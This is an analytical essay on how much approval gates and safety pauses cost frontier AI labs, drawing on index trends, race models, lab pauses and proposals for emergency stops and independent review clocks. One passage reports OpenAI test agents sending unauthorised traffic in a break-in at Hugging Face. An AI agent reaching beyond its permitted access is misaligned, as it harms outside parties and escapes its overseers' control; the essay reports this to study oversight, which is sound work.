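Suppose a lab is about to take the lead and its rival's next release date is fixed. If the lead would have lasted seven weeks, a one-week wait for approval costs the lab one of them. If it would have lasted five days, the same wait costs the lab the whole lead. A rough way to estimate how often that would happen is to assume that a rival is equally likely to overtake on any day. With a median lead of 49 days, the chance that a wait of $d$ days outlasts the lead is

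$$P = 1 - 2^{-d/49}$$

The chance is 3% for a two-day wait, 9% for a week, 18% for two weeks and 35% for a month. These chances matter less than they may seem to, because few customers change supplier over a one-point difference on an index.

Labs have more time before free alternatives catch up. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leaders by about three months on average. Many Chinese labs publish their weights. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said more recently that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A week is about 8% of a three-month lead, and 2 to 4% of a lead of 6 to 12 months.

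### What a delay costs in capability

The best models have gained about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch's own estimate is 14). A delay of $d$ days is therefore worth

$$\frac{15\,d}{365}\ \text{points}$$

| Delay | Index points |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.1 |
| 7 days | 0.3 |
| 14 days | 0.6 |
| 30 days | 1.2 |
| 42 days (Anthropic's delay to pretraining) | 1.7 |

OpenAI's five flagships from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 2.2 points each, so two weeks of progress is roughly a quarter of one of those gains, or about half a point. The same gap separated Grok 4 from o3-pro in July 2025, and it was well within the margin of error.

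Progress is less even than the average suggests. Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, when the best models before it stood at about 166. At 15 points a year, an 8-point lead should last about half a year, but OpenAI closed it in eight days. A lab's rivals are usually working on their own large steps at the same time, so the gap between two released models is a poor guide to how long a lead will last. A delay also keeps the whole step from customers until the model is released. Holding Fable 5.2 for two weeks would have kept 8 points from them during that time, even though the long-run trend adds only 0.6 points in two weeks.

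### Release, internal use and training

The same 14 days cost different things depending on where in a model's life the gate stands.

| Gate on | What stops during the wait | What carries on | Cost of a 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Sales of the new model | Research, including research that uses the new model | Two weeks of the new model's revenue, users and attention |
| Internal deployment | Research that uses the new model | Research that uses the previous model | Later models slip by roughly 1 to 7 days |
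| Training | The next model's training run | Experiments, testing and sales | Every later model slips by up to 14 days |

A wait before public release mostly postpones income, but some is lost, because a customer who signs a year's contract with a rival during those two weeks is gone for the year. The largest known example comes from Anthropic. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* reports Amodei's remark in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That delay is eight times the average wait for a committee that meets monthly. Anthropic still took the index record in June with Claude Fable 5, so the delay shortened its time in the lead by months but didn't keep it from leading.

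A gate on training has the widest effect because it delays everything built on that run. If Anthropic recovers none of its six-week pretraining delay, every model descended from that run will arrive about 1.7 points behind where it would otherwise have been on the same date. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei expects continuing smaller-scale research to offset part of the delay, though by no means all.

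A board could still require approval for large training runs with little delay, because a lab knows months in advance roughly when it wants to start one and can schedule the directors' meeting to match. Release approvals are harder to schedule because nobody knows when the last safety test will pass.

### When the model helps build its successor

A gate on internal deployment costs research speed. Suppose a new model makes a lab's research $s$ times as fast as the previous model did. Over $d$ days without it, the lab makes $d$ days of progress at the old pace, when it could have made $s \times d$. The loss, measured in days of ordinary progress, is

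$$(s - 1) \times d$$

A 14-day wait therefore loses 2.8 days of ordinary progress at $s = 1.2$ and 14 days at $s = 2$. Once researchers have the new model, they make up that ground at the faster pace, so later models slip by less:

$$d \left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

At $s = 2$, they do the missing 14 days of work in 7 days. The slip from one wait can never exceed the length of the wait, however large $s$ becomes.

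The value of $s$ depends on what the researchers would otherwise use, which is last month's model. Figures for AI against no AI are much too high for this purpose. The labs' own 2026 measurements give a range:

| Basis for the estimate | $s$ | Ordinary progress lost in 14 days | Slip in later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's yearly acceleration, spread over seven flagships | 1.1 | 1.4 days | 1.3 days |
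| Anthropic engineers' reports, for a 2.2-point step | 1.2 | 2.8 days | 2.3 days |
| The same reports, for an 8-point step | 2 | 14 days | 7 days |
| The same reports, for Claude against no AI | 4 | 42 days | 10.5 days |

The first row comes from METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. The Associated Press reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the gain due to AI. Anthropic released seven flagships in 2026, so if each contributed equally to the doubling, each added about 10%. The other rows use the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported while its models improved by 16 points, which implies that an 8-point step doubles productivity. The economists who analysed the fourfold figure thought it very likely too high, and faster engineers don't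 speed up the whole lab if a shortage of chips holds up experiments. For an ordinary update, $s$ is therefore probably nearer 1.1 or 1.2 than 2.

Anthropic has already adopted a wait of this kind. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the company's promise that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. If directors also had to approve the capabilities research, they could decide during those 14 days without lengthening the wait.

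Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants AI development to stop, thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly short. He assumes, for argument's sake, that six more generations of Claude will follow once AI systems are improving themselves, so the waits would total 84 days. His complaint fits the table, since a wait that delays a lab by two or three days per model also gives safety researchers very little time.

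Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days. At $s = 1.2$, a wait of that length would delay later models by 10 to 15 days each. Anthropic's median interval between flagships has been 52 days since late 2025, so by the time a 60-day wait ended, another model would usually have replaced the one its capability researchers were waiting to use.

The 14-day rule is hard for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability research and what counts as exempt safety research, and a better method for monitoring a model during training might count as either.

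### What race models predict

Economists and philosophers have built formal models of labs racing one another. In the best-known one, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their assumptions. Each team $i$ has a capability $c_i$ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, written here as $q_i$, which captures how likely it is to avoid a disaster. Safety takes time, so a team's score is

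$$c_i - q_i$$

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, the team with the highest score wins, but if its system causes a disaster, everyone gets zero. Each team can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety, which pushes the others to do the same. They found that more teams and more hostility between them can raise the risk of disaster and, more surprisingly, so can knowing more about one another's capabilities.

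In the simplest case, two teams know each other's capabilities and the loser gets nothing. The leader is ahead by $\Delta$, which is less than 1. It can set its safety level no higher than $\Delta$, because above that a rival that took no precautions would overtake it. At a safety level of $\Delta$, the risk of disaster is $1 - \Delta$.

If the leader has a board gate that takes a fixed time $\delta$, shorter than its lead, it still wins but has less time to spend on safety, and the risk rises to $1 - (\Delta - \delta)$. Suppose full precautions would take 100 days and the leader is 50 days ahead. Without a gate, it spends 50 days on safety and the risk is 50%. A 5-day gate leaves 45 days for safety and raises the risk to 55%. If both teams have the same gate, the delays cancel out and the risk stays at 50%. If only the trailing team has one, the leader has 55 days for safety and the risk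 falls to 45%.

So a short delay doesn't make the leader lose this race, but it leaves less time for other precautions. That conclusion assumes that the directors' review prevents nothing. If the review lowered the risk by more than five percentage points, the five-day delay in the example would be worthwhile. The model also covers a single race with one prize, whereas labs now release flagships every couple of months, so an overtaken lab soon gets another chance.

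*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which safety slows developers down. Developers need $W$ steps to reach supremacy in some field. Safe developers bear an extra cost and advance one step at a time, while unsafe ones skip the cost and move faster but risk a setback to themselves. Developers who ignore safety tend to win when $W$ is small. When $W$ is large, the rewards earned along the way matter more, and under some conditions society does better if developers take some risks.

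In this model, a fixed wait has little effect on a race between a safe and an unsafe developer. Suppose $W$ is 60 days of work for the safe developer and the unsafe one is 1.5 times as fast, so they finish on days 60 and 40. A 5-day board review moves the safe developer to day 65, but it would have lost anyway. The wait matters when two equally careful developers would have finished together and shared the prize, because the one with the slower board now gets none of it. A few days decide the result only when the labs are otherwise level and the winner takes everything, which is the case where the sign-off view is most plausible.

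Models that let labs choose when to act explain why a lab might rush even if it fears the consequences. Ordinary investment theory holds that the more a mistake costs, the more it pays to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds a large advantage for whoever comes first and finds that fear of coming second shrinks the value of waiting. In its results, players deploy early no matter how large the shared catastrophe could be. A variant in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) expresses the value of a little more delay as proportional to

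$$\frac{\partial \log \pi}{\partial \tau} - \frac{\lambda'(\tau)}{r + \lambda(\tau)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit from releasing at date $\tau$, $r$ is the interest rate, and $\lambda$ is the rate at which ruin occurs after a release on that date. Waiting is worthwhile when it lowers the combined rate $r + \lambda$ by a larger percentage than it lowers profit. If a month of safety work cuts the combined rate by 5% and the delay cuts profit by 3%, the lab should wait. If a rival is about to launch and the delay would cut profit by 30%, the lab should not wait, even though the safety work would still cut the combined rate by 5%.

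These models concern companies' desire to hurry, which a board with approval power could either resist or share. Directors who care mainly about the company's value would make the same calculation as its managers.

### Whether it is costly to pause alone

OpenAI has made the competitive argument itself. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman on 30 November 2026, proposes shared limits on how far AI may surpass people until developers have adequate safeguards. A News reports that they cited the competitive disadvantage of OpenAI's September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be careful without losing ground to rivals. The first limit would concern whether a lab can reliably monitor its model. Labs would compare models partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

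The September pause lasted 11 days, or about 0.45 index points at the average pace. It could have had a larger effect if it delayed GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2. If the pause delayed Astra by the full 11 days, OpenAI would otherwise have launched it on 6 November, three days before Fable 5.2, and would have reached customers first and received any publicity that came with that. But OpenAI has not tied the launch date to the pause, and the model might have needed the extra time anyway.

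Amodei had made a similar case in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time for safety work without them losing commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. He also says a cautious lab has reason to want to lead because it can then pull the others towards better practices more forcefully, though he accepts in a footnote that this still works to some extent from behind.

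The labs' situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, a comparison Axios makes in the headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Every lab might prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. Experts told Fortune (2026) that a lab that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, and that labs therefore want verifiable, government-backed rules. Lawfare quotes an earlier Anthropic statement that the company expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

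Anthropic then delayed a training run in November without waiting for anyone, and OpenAI had paused alone in September. Either the dilemma is weaker for short delays than for long ones, or the labs thought continuing was worse. Companies may also exaggerate how much they give up by delaying. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins, and that the products due that quarter arrived on time. The blog accepts that some date probably moved, because the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

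People who want the longest slowdowns have the best reason to insist on coordination. Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he says he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is far too short for that. If he is right, no lab or country can get enough time by slowing down alone. A week for directors to read a safety report is several hundred times shorter, so an argument against unilateral pauses of years has little bearing on it.

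A further objection is that delaying a release need not delay later progress. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, so holding ChatGPT back until the spring could not have made GPT-4 weaker. Established labs already had the money to keep working at close to full speed. But ChatGPT brought investors, customers and talented people into the field sooner, which probably sped up later models. The size of this effect depends on whether investors responded to the release of a famous product or to the abilities of the best available model. If they responded to abilities, GPT-4 would have attracted much of the same investment a few months later.

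The same reasoning applies to a board gate on public release, because the lab's researchers can use the new model during the wait. Lost revenue may eventually mean fewer chips, but losing five days of sales is unlikely to change a chip order that a company places years ahead.

### When the urgent decision is to stop

Slow approval can do more harm when a lab urgently needs to halt a training run, withdraw a model or release a fix than when it is waiting to launch a new model. The competitive argument leaves out these cases because it is based only on the harm delay does to the lab, not to people exposed to a faulty system.

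*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) draws on a United Nations panel's account of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Fortune reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. The two-month gap came from a failure to recognise what was happening, and no approval was pending, so a committee able to meet within the hour would not have helped.

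Once staff recognise a danger, requiring prior approval to stop the system would be harmful. If only a committee that meets monthly could order a stop, the system would run for 15 more days on average. The usual remedy is to let one person stop the work and require wider agreement only to resume. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Toyota's production line, where any worker can pull a cord to halt the factory and may not be punished for it. They suggest giving outside supervisors of AI labs the power to order a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, with a fast right of appeal. OpenAI's rule that staff should pause an activity unless they can dismiss an alarm within 30 minutes follows the same principle.

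A strictly worded board gate could delay repairs. Fixing a newly discovered flaw may require retraining the model, and the gate would cover the retrained model as a new version. The flawed version could stay in use while the safer one waited for board approval. The lab can go back to an older version in the meantime, unless people have already downloaded the weights.

A lab could let managers release repairs immediately and have the directors review them within a few days. But that would give managers under pressure a reason to call an ordinary upgrade a repair, and the joint body that reviewed Microsoft's early GPT-4 tests in India approved them only after they had begun. To work, the exception would need a checkable limit, such as a rule that the repaired model may not score higher on the dangerous-capability tests than the version it replaces.

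### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that labs publish two durations for each new model generation. The first, time to build, runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second, time to check, is how long an independent team with full access takes to finish a review whose scope it set in advance. The review covers what the system can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained.

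The two numbers would show whether checking is keeping up as AI speeds up building. Suppose a lab builds a model every 40 days and one team needs 50 days to check each. The backlog grows by 10 days with every model, so after six models the team is two months behind. Such a backlog is one form of what the paper calls "review debt". A lab has review debt when it trains or deploys a new generation of models before anyone has adequately assessed the serious uncertainties and incidents from the previous one.

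They present the comparison as a warning indicator and see no reason in principle why checking must take less time than training. They also caution that a review's length doesn't determine its quality. They expect labs to manipulate both clocks as soon as the numbers matter, for instance by starting the building clock late or defining the review narrowly. They therefore recommend that an independent supervisor keep the raw logs and that, until one exists, the lab publish its definitions along with its numbers. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

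The lab would also publish in advance which parts of the review it must finish before the next big step. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish publishing that rule from making it binding. One lab could publish the rule alone, since doing so need not slow it down or reveal its capabilities. A binding stop would put the first lab to accept it at a disadvantage, so they would have it take effect only after a set number of labs had signed. That directly answers the argument about competitive disadvantage, but the stop would have no force until rivals agreed.

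Some of their claims about speed are less well supported. They say of surgeons, pilots, auditors and judges who sign for their decisions that "None of them is slower for it", but offer no measurements. In the surveys of software teams, outside approval was associated with slower delivery. A signature from the person already doing the work probably adds very little delay, but consent from someone who has to learn about the work first is a different arrangement.

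Under the proposed escalation path, a supervisor's concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step, including the board's. OpenAI's rules for its Safety and Security Committee contain no such limit. The two clocks would not measure how long directors take to decide, because a slow decision after a finished review falls outside both. To measure that wait, a lab would also have to publish the day its directors received the completed review and the day they decided.
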